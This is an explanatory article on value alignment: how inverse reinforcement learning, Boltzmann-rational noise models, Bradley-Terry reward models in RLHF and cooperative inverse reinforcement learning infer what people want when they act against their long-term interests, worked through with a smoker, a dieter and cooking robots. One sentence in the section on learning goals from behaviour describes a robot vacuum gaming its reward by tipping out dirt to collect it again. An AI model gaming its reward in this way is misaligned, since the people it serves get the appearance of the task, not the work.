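# How value alignment models human goals when people act against their long-term interests

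## Goals, choices and long-term interests

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system's objectives match those of the people it serves. One family of methods infers what people want from what they do, or from which of two options they pick. This inference easily goes wrong when people act against their long-term interests. For example, a woman might smoke every day but regret the habit and wish to quit. A year of her shopping receipts alone would fit either conclusion about what she wants, so a household assistant that orders her shopping could keep buying cigarettes because it infers that she wants them, or leave them off the list because it infers that she wants to stop.

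*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this smoker to show that a model that predicts her behaviour well may still be wrong about what she values. Her situation is common. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues estimated from a 2022 household survey that 28.8 million American adults smoked. About 68 per cent of them wanted to quit and 53 per cent had tried in the past year, but fewer than 9 per cent had recently succeeded.

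### The basic terms

A choice is a single act, such as a smoker lighting a cigarette. A preference is a ranking of options, and the same smoker may rank getting through the day without smoking above smoking. Revealed preference is the assumption that whatever a person chooses is what she prefers. Under that assumption, the smoker prefers to smoke, and her stated wish to quit does not reflect a real preference.

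A goal is something a person is trying to bring about, as when a smoker tries to quit by the summer. Goals compete and come in degrees, so researchers usually replace them with a reward function (economists say utility function), which gives each outcome or action a number for how much she values it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard theory assumes preferences are complete, meaning that she can rank any two options, and transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Under these conditions, the reward function gives the higher number to whichever option she prefers. But on Sunday evening the smoker ranks abstaining above smoking, and on Monday morning, with a packet in her hand, she may reverse that ranking. A single ranking can include both preferences only if Sunday and Monday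 count as different situations.

A smoker's policy describes what she does in each situation. She might have a cigarette with her first coffee, none in front of her daughter, and several at a party. Her planner is whatever turns her reward function into that policy, including all her biases and errors. An observer sees only parts of the policy. If she smokes every day, her reward function could favor smoking and her planner could be efficient, or she could much prefer to stop and have a planner that makes her give in to temptation.

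A person's long-term interest is how well things go for her over time. People disagree about which standard to measure this by, but a working definition is what she would choose when she is not facing temptation.

### Why a choice can miss a long-term interest

People sometimes act against their own interests because of a false belief. Evans and colleagues describe a person who sets out for a noodle shop, not knowing that it has closed, and ends up eating at a vegetarian café further along. An observer who assumes that she knew about the closure will wrongly infer that she prefers vegetarian food. Her only mistake was thinking the shop was open, and her choice would have been sensible if it had been.

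A similar case arises when people don't yet know their own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a film-goer who tries a range of genres before finding that she likes thrillers best. Her early choices are poor guides to what she enjoys, but they aren't errors in any ordinary sense, since sampling is how she finds out. The paper's theoretical results show that an observer can work out which option is best for such a learner if her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero over time. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of her reward function, and so of how much she values everything else.

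Poor planning is different again, because a person can have all the facts and still combine them badly. Suppose a father has to buy paint, post a parcel and collect his son from school at three. He knows the distances and opening hours, and he cares most about reaching the school on time, but he takes the stops in an order that makes him twenty minutes late. Judged by the outcome alone, he seems to care more about the errands than about collecting his son on time.

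People can give in to temptation even when they know the relevant facts and reason correctly. In another example from Evans and colleagues, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which passes a doughnut shop. She prefers the café from a distance, but when she reaches the shop door she prefers the doughnut and goes in. Psychologists and economists call this stronger preference for immediate rewards present bias. A common formal model of it is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over a short wait and more gradually after that. Alice also planned badly, because she didn't foresee that she would give in. Real lapses often combine causes in this way.

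The last kind of mistake is the random slip, as when a cook reaches for the sugar and picks up the salt. Such slips don't favour salt over sugar in the long run, and an observer can learn almost nothing from them about the cook's taste. Much of the technical literature treats every kind of mistake this way, using an assumption called Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often and err at random the rest of the time.

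Random slips average out over many observations, while systematic errors can accumulate. Someone who wants to abstain but slips at random on one day in ten will smoke on about ten days in a hundred, whereas a daily smoker smokes on all hundred. An observer who allows only for random slips will therefore grow more confident each week that the daily smoker wants to smoke. Evans and colleagues warn that if a bias keeps a person from an option she prefers, a model with unstructured errors may infer that she never preferred it.

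The causes also require different kinds of help. A leaflet on lung disease might change the behaviour of a smoker who underestimates the risk. It does little for a smoker who knows the risk, gives in anyway, and would be glad to have the cigarettes out of reach.

### When the mistake is the observer's

Some choices look like lapses only because the observer is wrong about the person's goal. Nearly a third of the smokers in the American survey did not express an interest in quitting. An assistant that hid cigarettes from one of them would override her preference, at least as she reports it. The true share of smokers who are content to smoke may be higher, since VanFrank and colleagues caution that the answers are self-reported and subject to social desirability bias, the tendency to give respectable-sounding answers.

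In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a small example of the same confusion. A woman wants to cook soup with the help of a robot that initially believes she wants salad. Only the salad contains spinach, and at one point she waits when someone making salad would add it. Her waiting makes sense because she wants soup, but if the robot still believes she wants salad, it looks like an unexplained mistake.

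An observer can be wrong about a person's options as well as her goals. Counselling and medication improve the odds of quitting smoking, yet only 38 per cent of the Americans who tried to quit used either, which might suggest bad planning or half-hearted intentions. VanFrank and colleagues point instead to possible barriers such as drug shortages and limits on insurance cover, and report that the figure was about 20 per cent among uninsured people. Some of those people may never have had the option an observer would blame them for rejecting. Zeng and colleagues name the assumption that the observer knows all of a person's options as a limitation of a standard model of choice.

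### Weighing the explanations

Bayesian updating lets an observer hold several explanations at once and shift weight between them as evidence arrives. The observer gives each hypothesis a starting probability, multiplies it by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior. In symbols:

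P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a smoker either wants to quit or is content to smoke. The survey suggests starting odds of roughly two to one that she wants to quit, or 67 per cent. Suppose also, using invented figures, that contented smokers smoke every day and those who want to quit smoke on nine days in ten. If she smokes today, the odds become 2 × 0.9 to 1, and the probability that she wants to quit falls to 64 per cent. If she then throws away a half-full packet, which we assume is ten times as likely from someone who wants to quit, the odds rise to 18 to 1, or about 95 per cent.

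If the observer instead believes that people who want to quit smoke only by random slip, on one day in ten, today's cigarette alone cuts the probability that the woman wants to quit from 67 to 17 per cent. Another tomorrow cuts it to 2 per cent. Her behaviour is the same in both calculations, so the observer's model of how she plans almost entirely determines the answer.

### Why machines learn goals from behaviour

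People are bad at writing goals down, so doing that is not a simple way to avoid these hazards. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point for each piece of dirt it picks up scores best by tipping the dirt out and collecting it again. Driving is harder to specify. A programmer could list what a good driver does, but would then have to decide how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. This example comes from *Learning from humans*, Jordan Alexander's introduction to the field in The Gradient. Conversation may be the hardest case, because it has no outside result, like a win or a loss in Go, to show whether an answer was helpful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore describes text generation as a decision problem whose reward function is missing, so developers have to construct one from human data.

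Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer an agent's preferences, expressed as a reward function, from its behaviour, so that the designer does not have to specify the reward by hand (Arora and Doshi, 2018). Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and Ng and Russell formalised it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They assume that the observed behaviour is optimal and search for a reward function under which no other action would have done better in any situation. Many reward functions meet this condition, including a useless one that gives every outcome zero, so Ng and Russell favoured those under which the observed behaviour outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin.

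Ng and Russell wanted a machine to infer the reward function, rather than just copy the behaviour, because they saw the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A record of where and when a smoker lights up offers little guidance if she moves house or changes jobs, but knowing that she wants to quit would still be useful. However, the smoker violates the assumption that people behave optimally, and Ng and Russell listed suboptimal behaviour among the problems for later work.

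Later researchers gradually loosened the original set-up. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), used expert demonstrations to learn tasks, such as driving, whose trade-offs are hard to write out. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir made the method Bayesian, so that it returned a probability distribution over reward functions. Evans and colleagues then added false beliefs and temptation to the model of the person, and inferred these together with what the person values.

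Today's language models inherit part of this approach through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version that Zeng and colleagues describe, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores in most cases, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. The underlying model of choice is decades older than chatbots, and economists have used it to study how city dwellers choose how to travel. It remains in use because the original difficulty remains. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how developers who could not easily check helpfulness or safety by program combined automated checks with written grading criteria and reward models calibrated to human judgments. However, the evidence has changed from the behaviour of someone pursuing her own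 task, as in Ng and Russell's work, to the judgments of raters who may never live with the consequences of the answers they compare.

### Two meanings of "pragmatic"

Methods of this sort are pragmatic in the everyday sense. They use a simplified model of the person, track uncertainty where they can, and are meant to be good enough to act on. Linguists use the word more narrowly, for the way listeners go beyond the literal content of an utterance by asking why the speaker chose it. If a friend says that some of the guests have left, the listener infers that others are still there. Fisac and colleagues apply this narrower sense to robots. Their pragmatic robot assumes that the woman in the kitchen knows it is watching and picks her actions partly to inform it, so it takes her waiting as a hint that she doesn't want spinach. A method can be pragmatic in either sense without the other, since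 a workable system may take every action literally and a system that looks for messages may be far too slow to use.

The smoker's morning cigarette is probably not a message to anyone, and an assistant that treated it as one could be badly misled. Her remark that she wishes she could stop is a message, though people also say such things out of politeness or guilt. The cigarette and the remark suggest opposite goals. The assistant has to work out what it may infer from them, how sure it can be, and what it should do the next time she asks it to order cigarettes.

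## Treating mistakes as random noise

Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people tend to choose what they value more and otherwise err at random, takes its name from a formula in physics. The formula gives each available action a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum only makes the probabilities add up to one, so researchers usually shorten the rule to P(action) ∝ exp(β × value).

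The number β sets how closely choices follow values. Suppose smoking today is worth 1 to a woman and abstaining is worth 0. If β is 0, her values have no effect and she smokes half the time. If β is 1, she smokes with probability e ÷ (e + 1), or 73 per cent, and if β is 5, with probability above 99 per cent. As β approaches infinity, her chance of making a mistake approaches zero. Ng and Russell assumed this mistake-free behaviour when they formalised IRL.

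The rule also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. With β at 1, a person chooses the worse of two options about 48 per cent of the time if their values differ by 0.1, but only about 5 per cent of the time if they differ by 3. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes the rule as the most common model of human feedback and sees this property as a strength, since people make more errors when a comparison is hard.

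### The smoker in numbers

Bayes' rule turns the formula around, so that an assistant can go from a person's actions to a posterior over her possible reward functions.

Suppose the assistant starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the woman it shops for, that smoking is worth +1 to her and that it is worth −1. Abstaining is worth 0 under both. She smokes on nine days out of ten. With β at 1, her chance of smoking on any given day is 73 per cent if she prefers smoking and 27 per cent if she prefers abstaining. The first figure is e times the second, so each day of smoking multiplies the odds that she prefers smoking by e, and the day of abstaining divides them by e. After the ten days, the odds that she prefers smoking are e⁸, or about 2,981 to 1.

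With β at 0.1, her daily chance of smoking is about 52 per cent on one hypothesis and 48 per cent on the other. Each day shifts the odds by a factor of only e^0.1, about 1.1, and the ten days together give e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1. The assistant was nearly certain that she prefers smoking, and now assigns that a probability of 69 per cent.

Adding noise in this way lowers the assistant's confidence but never reverses its conclusion. More data can also restore that confidence. With β still at 0.1, ninety days of smoking and ten of abstaining bring the odds back to 2,981 to 1. For any β above zero, a person in the model picks the option she values less on fewer than half of all occasions, so the model can't describe a woman who wants to abstain but smokes nine days in ten.

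A negative β would describe her behaviour here. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the term "anti-rational" for the extreme case, in which a person always takes the worst option. With β at −1, the same ten days favour "prefers to abstain" by 2,981 to 1. But a negative β would be an odd description of all her choices, because she would then also tend to buy the coffee she likes least.

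### From single choices to plans

Most choices have consequences beyond the moment, so in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir put into the exponent the total reward a person can expect if she takes an action now and acts perfectly afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. They multiplied this total by a number that serves as β, which they described as the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well.

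"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" infers a distribution over reward functions because a single answer often implies more certainty than the evidence supports. In one of the paper's examples, an agent keeps taking an action that leads at random to one of three places, and it could be seeking any of them. The paper also shows that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of its own. If the observer knows the whole policy, the policy is optimal, and the prior assumes that most rewards are close to zero, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward function in the posterior.

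Calculating the posterior exactly is usually impractical, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it with a random walk through possible reward functions. They tested the method on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 situations, using simulated agents that either had not quite finished learning the task or planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's did, but these agents' errors were fairly mild. The method also assumes that the agent's policy stays the same over time, which fits an expert who has finished learning better than a woman who resolves on Sunday not to smoke and then smokes on Monday.

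Applying the rule one action at a time can make equally good plans unequally likely. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes home, two of which begin with the same turn. If she chooses turn by turn, the rule gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and each of the others 25 per cent. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the rule to whole routes instead, so that equally good routes are equally likely. They justified this by the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over routes match the average features of the routes that drivers take, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and the principle is to choose the one that assumes no further preferences.

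Ziebart and colleagues fitted this model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route matched 79 per cent of the distance the driver covered, compared with 77 per cent for the turn-by-turn rule and 72 per cent for a model that picks the fastest route. The simple model predicted routes decently, but taxi drivers are close to a best case because they repeat the same task all day and a bad route soon delays them.

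### Comparisons and other signals

Jeon and colleagues noticed that the same formula covers many kinds of feedback besides demonstrations. To apply it, an observer needs to know which options the person was choosing from and to translate each one into something the machine might do. Suppose the woman cancels her assistant's weekly order of cigarettes. Her options were to cancel it or let it through, which translate into a week without a delivery and a week with one. Cancelling is then evidence that she prefers the week without. By the same reasoning, letting the order through is evidence that she wants the cigarettes, though she may not have noticed the order. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. When nobody has shown the person an explicit list of options, the observer has to guess the list and may guess wrongly.

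The easiest case is a comparison between two options, where the set is explicit. The formula then becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and underlies RLHF:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

Developers adjust a reward model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a rater who finds both answers excellent can supply the same evidence as one who finds both poor.

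This curve has at least two justifications. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out the older one, which comes from economics. In this account, a rater has a fixed hidden value for each answer. Each time she judges, a separate random error distorts each value, and she picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probabilities of her choices match the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

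The other justification starts from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough option. Jeon and colleagues assume that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by some fixed amount. Among the patterns of choice with that shortfall, the one with maximum entropy is Boltzmann-rational, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. They conclude that the model captures bounded rationality, the idea that people choose with limited time and attention.

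Abdel Sadek and colleagues disagree, because following the rule exactly would require a perfect estimate of every option's value, which people with limited time and attention lack. Their objection seems right about how people decide. The derivation fixes only the average size of a person's errors and does not explain how they arise.

### Acting on the posterior

A posterior lets an assistant choose an action while it is still unsure of the goal. The most direct way is to average each action's value over the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. Take the assistant that reached a 69 per cent probability that the woman prefers smoking, with β at 0.1. Suppose that an order of cigarettes is worth +1 to her if she prefers smoking and −1 if she doesn't, while no order is worth 0. The order has an expected value of 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38, so the assistant should place it. Ramachandran and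 Amir proved more generally that if a system must act on what it already knows, it minimises its expected loss by doing whatever is best for the average of the reward functions in its posterior.

The assistant might do better by asking. If the woman's answer would settle what she prefers, there is a 69 per cent chance that the assistant places an order worth 1, and a 31 per cent chance that it places none. The expected value rises to 0.69, so the question is worth asking if the bother to her is less than 0.31. With β at 1, the assistant puts the chance that she prefers to abstain at about one in 3,000, and the same question is worth almost nothing. An assistant that assumes too little noise will therefore stop asking while it still needs the answers.

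Waiting for more evidence is a third option, but it helps only if the evidence could change the decision. With β at 0.1, one more day of evidence changes the odds by about a tenth, so the woman would have to abstain for more than eight days in a row before leaving the cigarettes off the list looked better.

Jeon and colleagues propose choosing, from the kinds of question available, the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one likely to narrow the posterior most. In their simulated mazes, demonstrations were most informative at the start, and comparisons worked better later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that the best choice depends on β. Demonstrations were more informative when the simulated person was reliable, and comparisons when she was erratic. Someone choosing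 almost at random from a huge range of routes will usually produce one that gives little information about her goal, whereas a good comparison leaves out the uninformative options.

### Uncertainty about β

All these calculations treat β as known. In practice, an assistant may be unsure both what the woman values and how reliably her choices reflect it. Suppose it considers β equally likely to be 1 or 0.1. Averaged over the two, her choices over the ten days favour "prefers smoking" by about 27 to 1. They are also evidence that β is 1, because people who choose almost at random are rarely so regular. The same choices are nearly eight times as probable with β at 1 as at 0.1.

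The assistant can learn β in this way only because the two hypotheses fix the value of smoking at +1 or −1. If that value could be any number, the assistant could not determine β, because the formula contains only the product of β and the value. A woman who values smoking at 2 with β at 1 behaves exactly like one who values it at 1 with β at 2.

Researchers have often set β to 1 by default. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated it by first measuring how well people pursued a goal the experimenters had chosen. In simulations, overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. If a person never errs, her true reward function remains among the best explanations of her choices whatever β the observer assumes. If she makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, and the observer grows confident in the wrong reward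 function. Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a low value when β is uncertain.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried this with seven volunteers, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β improved what the system learned from their steering but made little difference to what it learned from their comparisons, which were already nearly perfect. The study is tiny, and the calibration depends on people adopting a goal on request. That may work for steering through a grid, but an experimenter can't make someone want cigarettes by asking.

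In RLHF, the same problem appears as disagreement about how much to trust each rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common solution that gives each rater a separate β, and criticises it for reducing each person to one number that holds in all contexts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) supports this criticism. Its analysis of two datasets found that demographic and psychological traits did little to predict which raters would be inconsistent, and that inconsistency depended on the combination of rater and topic.

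*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets β vary with context and estimates it together with the reward. The method also puts confidence bounds on the reward, so a system choosing among candidate answers can pick the one with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate.

### When errors have a direction

The noise model has lasted partly because it adds only one number to a theory of perfect choice. It also gives even a mistaken action some probability, so a single lapse doesn't rule out the true goal. The model is convenient to compute with, too. For a problem like the taxi routes, Ziebart and colleagues could use standard optimisation methods without the risk of getting stuck on a second-best answer.

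Truly random errors do little lasting harm if there is enough data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which simulated noise reversed 33.6 per cent of 300,000 preference labels. The results still followed the learning trend predicted by the paper's theory, though slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that the noise would average out with more samples. However, the noise was generated from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the experiment tests only the kind of error the method assumes, not the other kinds people make.

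Some of those other errors don't fit any set of scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points to cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. A rater might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for tone, and C over A for brevity. The Bradley-Terry model can treat such a cycle only as random noise, even if the rater would repeat it every time.

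A lower β can partly compensate for a bias. Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, who gave too little weight to later rewards, and found that estimating β led to better decisions than using the default. Estimating β brought no improvement for simulated people who were too optimistic about their chances, and systems that knew the true bias often did far better than those using either the estimated or the default β. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt inference much more than the simulated irrationalities themselves did.

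Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested what happens when most of the labels share a bias. In one example, the Linda problem, people hear about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke errors like this, then fine-tuned a language model on these preferences.

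Before fine-tuning, the model gave the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Afterwards it did so about 1.7 per cent of the time, and fixing β at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 made almost no difference. As in the smoker calculation, a lower β for every choice weakens all the evidence equally, so the majority of choices still determines the result. The model's accuracy fell far below the 25 per cent of labels that were correct because fine-tuning pushes a model towards whichever answer scores highest.

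Horter and colleagues then gave each comparison its own β. A second language model estimated the probability that bias explained the rater's choice, and choices it rated as likely biased received a β close to 0. Accuracy rose to 67.6 per cent. The gain depended on how well the second model detected bias. For the four kinds of bias it detected little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point. Correcting the model's errors also required a small set of examples with known answers. The biased raters were simulated.

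The same method could reverse the verdict on the smoker. If a judge considers each cigarette a likely lapse and gives it a β of 0.1, while the day of abstaining keeps a β of 1, the nine cigarettes multiply the odds that she prefers smoking by e^0.9 and the abstinent day divides them by e. The evidence now favours "prefers to abstain" by about 1.1 to 1. The reversal comes entirely from the judge's opinion that smoking is the lapse. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's choices risks paternalism, but their questions have correct answers, and there is no answer key for whether this woman should smoke. A judge who thought she abstained that day only to please her family could instead give that day the low β and the cigarettes a β of 1, and would find that the evidence favours "prefers smoking" by more than 7,000 to 1.

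## Reading actions as messages about goals

The methods described so far assume that people act as if nobody were watching them. That assumption suits taxi drivers recorded by GPS, but a woman who shares a kitchen with a robot may know that it is learning from her and change what she does to help it.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a person who makes coffee every morning. A robot that inferred her reward function and adopted it as its own would want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. It would also learn slowly from watching her make coffee efficiently. She could teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare coffee.

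### A game with one shared reward

Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows. Later papers often call it an assistance game. It has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and the robot
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
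- Θ, the set of possible goals, of which the human knows the true one, θ
- R, the reward that both players receive, which depends on the state, both actions and θ
- P₀, the starting probabilities of states and goals, which both players know
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards

A robot that knows θ can get more reward for both itself and the human. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though these rules don't reward teaching or learning directly.

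Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot takes over and makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would do best to make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot using standard IRL would learn from this only that she prefers paperclips by some margin. If it initially considered all margins equally likely, it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead made one of each, her two items would be worth 0.04 less, but the robot would conclude that she values the two kinds about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

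Acting like an expert working alone is therefore not always best when a learner is watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this, and also showed how to find the best pair of strategies by treating the game as a decision problem for a single planner. The robot only needs to keep track of its current posterior over goals, rather than everything the human has done. However, this solution assumes that both players are perfectly rational and can agree on their strategies before the game begins.

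### Solving for both players at once

Fisac and colleagues wanted a solution that works when people make mistakes and have agreed on nothing with the robot in advance. This is difficult because the robot must reason about the woman, who is reasoning about the robot's beliefs about her, and so on without end. Their pragmatic-pedagogic solution ends this regress by requiring how the woman chooses and how the robot interprets her choices to be consistent with each other.

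The woman follows the Boltzmann rule, but the value in the exponent now includes what the robot will learn from her action. This value, Q, is the total reward that the pair can expect:

Q = reward now + γ × expected Q at the next step, given the robot's updated belief

The model assumes the person sees the robot's action before choosing her own and can estimate what it currently believes. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using her choice probabilities as the likelihoods, and takes the action with the highest expected Q. Her choice probabilities and the robot's update depend on each other, so the solution is a fixed point, where recalculating either one from the other changes nothing.

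Invented numbers for the soup and salad example show how this works. The robot assigns an 80 per cent probability to the woman wanting salad and 20 per cent to her wanting soup. She can add spinach or wait, and she always waits if she wants soup. If she wants salad, adding spinach now is worth 1 to her, while waiting is worth 0.9 if the robot carries on with the salad and nothing if it switches to soup. To keep the sums simple, suppose β is 5 and the robot makes each dish with the probability it assigns to her wanting it.

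A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew her goal. A woman who wanted salad would then wait 38 per cent of the time, so seeing her wait lowers the robot's probability of salad from 80 to 60 per cent. But if she knows the robot will react this way, waiting is riskier for her, and she would do it only 9 per cent of the time if she wanted salad. A robot that expects this lowers its probability of salad to 27 per cent when she waits, which makes waiting riskier still. Further rounds lower that probability to 8, 4 and then 3 per cent, where it settles, so even a short delay becomes strong evidence that she wants soup.

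Fisac and colleagues tried the full method in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with three ingredients. Spinach can be absent or chopped, tomatoes can be absent, chopped or puréed, and bread can be absent, sliced or toasted. Either player can slice and chop, but only the robot can purée and toast. The robot began by treating four recipes as equally likely, and the pair succeeded only if they made the one that the simulated human wanted. Their rates of success were:

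| Simulated human | Pragmatic-pedagogic CIRL | Standard IRL |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| β = 5 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Perfectly rational | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The advantage is small when the human is erratic and large when she is fairly reliable. But the human's behavior differs between the two columns, as well as the robot's. In the standard IRL runs she ignores the robot's uncertainty, and in the CIRL runs she teaches in exactly the way the robot expects. The results therefore don't show how well a pragmatic robot would do with someone who isn't teaching, and Fisac and colleagues tested no real people.

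There may also be more than one solution. In one example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours works, but so does swapping them, as long as both players expect the swap. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, and Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots will need to do the same.

Larger games were at first very slow to solve because the original method had to consider every rule that assigns a human action to each possible goal. With five actions and four recipes there are 5⁴, or 625, such rules at each step, and each extra recipe multiplies the number by five. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this search by calculating the human's best reply directly from the robot's plan, which made exact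 methods faster by several orders of magnitude. In the paper's larger cooking games, the simulated human sometimes took an action that was worse in itself but signaled more clearly what she wanted.

Their method also allows for imperfect people, as long as the probability of each action depends only on the Q-values. Boltzmann errors meet this condition, but a craving may not if the smell of cake makes a person reach for it regardless of what the robot will do next.

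### A lapse read as a message

Suppose a woman on a diet takes a slice of cake. Her household robot initially puts the chance that she is dieting at 50 per cent. A literal robot might expect a dieter to take cake 30 per cent of the time and someone who isn't dieting to take it 70 per cent of the time. After seeing her take the slice, it lowers the chance that she is dieting to 30 per cent.

A pragmatic robot expects more of a dieter. Taking cake in front of the robot might lead it to buy more, so a dieter who had this in mind would hardly ever do it, perhaps on 5 per cent of occasions. Someone who wanted the robot to buy cake would make this plain by taking it on 90 per cent. The same slice now lowers the probability that she is dieting to about 5 per cent:

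0.5 × 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

If she gave in to temptation, she wasn't trying to tell the robot anything, and both robots have moved towards the wrong answer. The pragmatic one has moved much further, so it has less reason to ask her before it buys more cake. The figures are illustrative, and this conclusion is an inference from the two models, not an experimental result.

If she leaves the cake alone the next evening, the literal robot's estimate returns to 50 per cent, but the pragmatic robot's rises only to 35 per cent. If she takes cake on seven evenings out of ten, the odds against the diet reach about 30 to 1 for the literal robot and about 700,000 to 1 for the pragmatic one.

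The pragmatic reading works better when she means to inform the robot. If she pointedly leaves the cake on the first evening, the pragmatic robot raises its probability that she is dieting to 90 per cent, while the literal robot raises it only to 70. The robot has to work out which of her actions are meant for it. If it assumed that she was equally likely to be signalling or not, whether or not she was on a diet, the first slice would lower its probability to about 18 per cent. This assumption reduces the error, but the robot still treats the slice as stronger evidence that she is not dieting than it would under the literal reading.

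### Whether to assume that people are teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse for a robot to take a teacher literally or to mistake someone who isn't teaching for a teacher. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on grass. A person who isn't teaching may use the pavement even if grass is allowed, because both routes suit her. A teacher would cross the grass to show that it is allowed. A pragmatic robot, which assumes that people are teaching, will therefore become too confident that grass is forbidden when it sees someone who isn't teaching use the pavement.

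They proved that the literal robot is safer in one specific sense. A literal robot paired with a teacher never does worse than a pragmatic robot, which expects teaching, paired with someone who isn't teaching. This is because the literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, since a teacher by definition improves on ordinary behaviour. And with someone who isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because its behaviour is the best reply to hers. If the person is teaching, however, the pragmatic robot has the best reply and does at least as well as the literal one.

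The proof gives a designer a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't show which robot does better on average. That also depends on how many people teach and how much a pragmatic robot gains when they do.

Milli and Dragan then studied real people, using demonstrations that 60 online participants had given in an earlier experiment. Each participant moved towards a goal worth ten points through a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others also earned money for the points of a learner who would watch their demonstration, and these participants tended to visit more of the safe colours and walk over safe tiles repeatedly. The robots then had to infer which colours were safe.

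As the theory predicted, a pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than a literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot did no better than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach. It was slightly less accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

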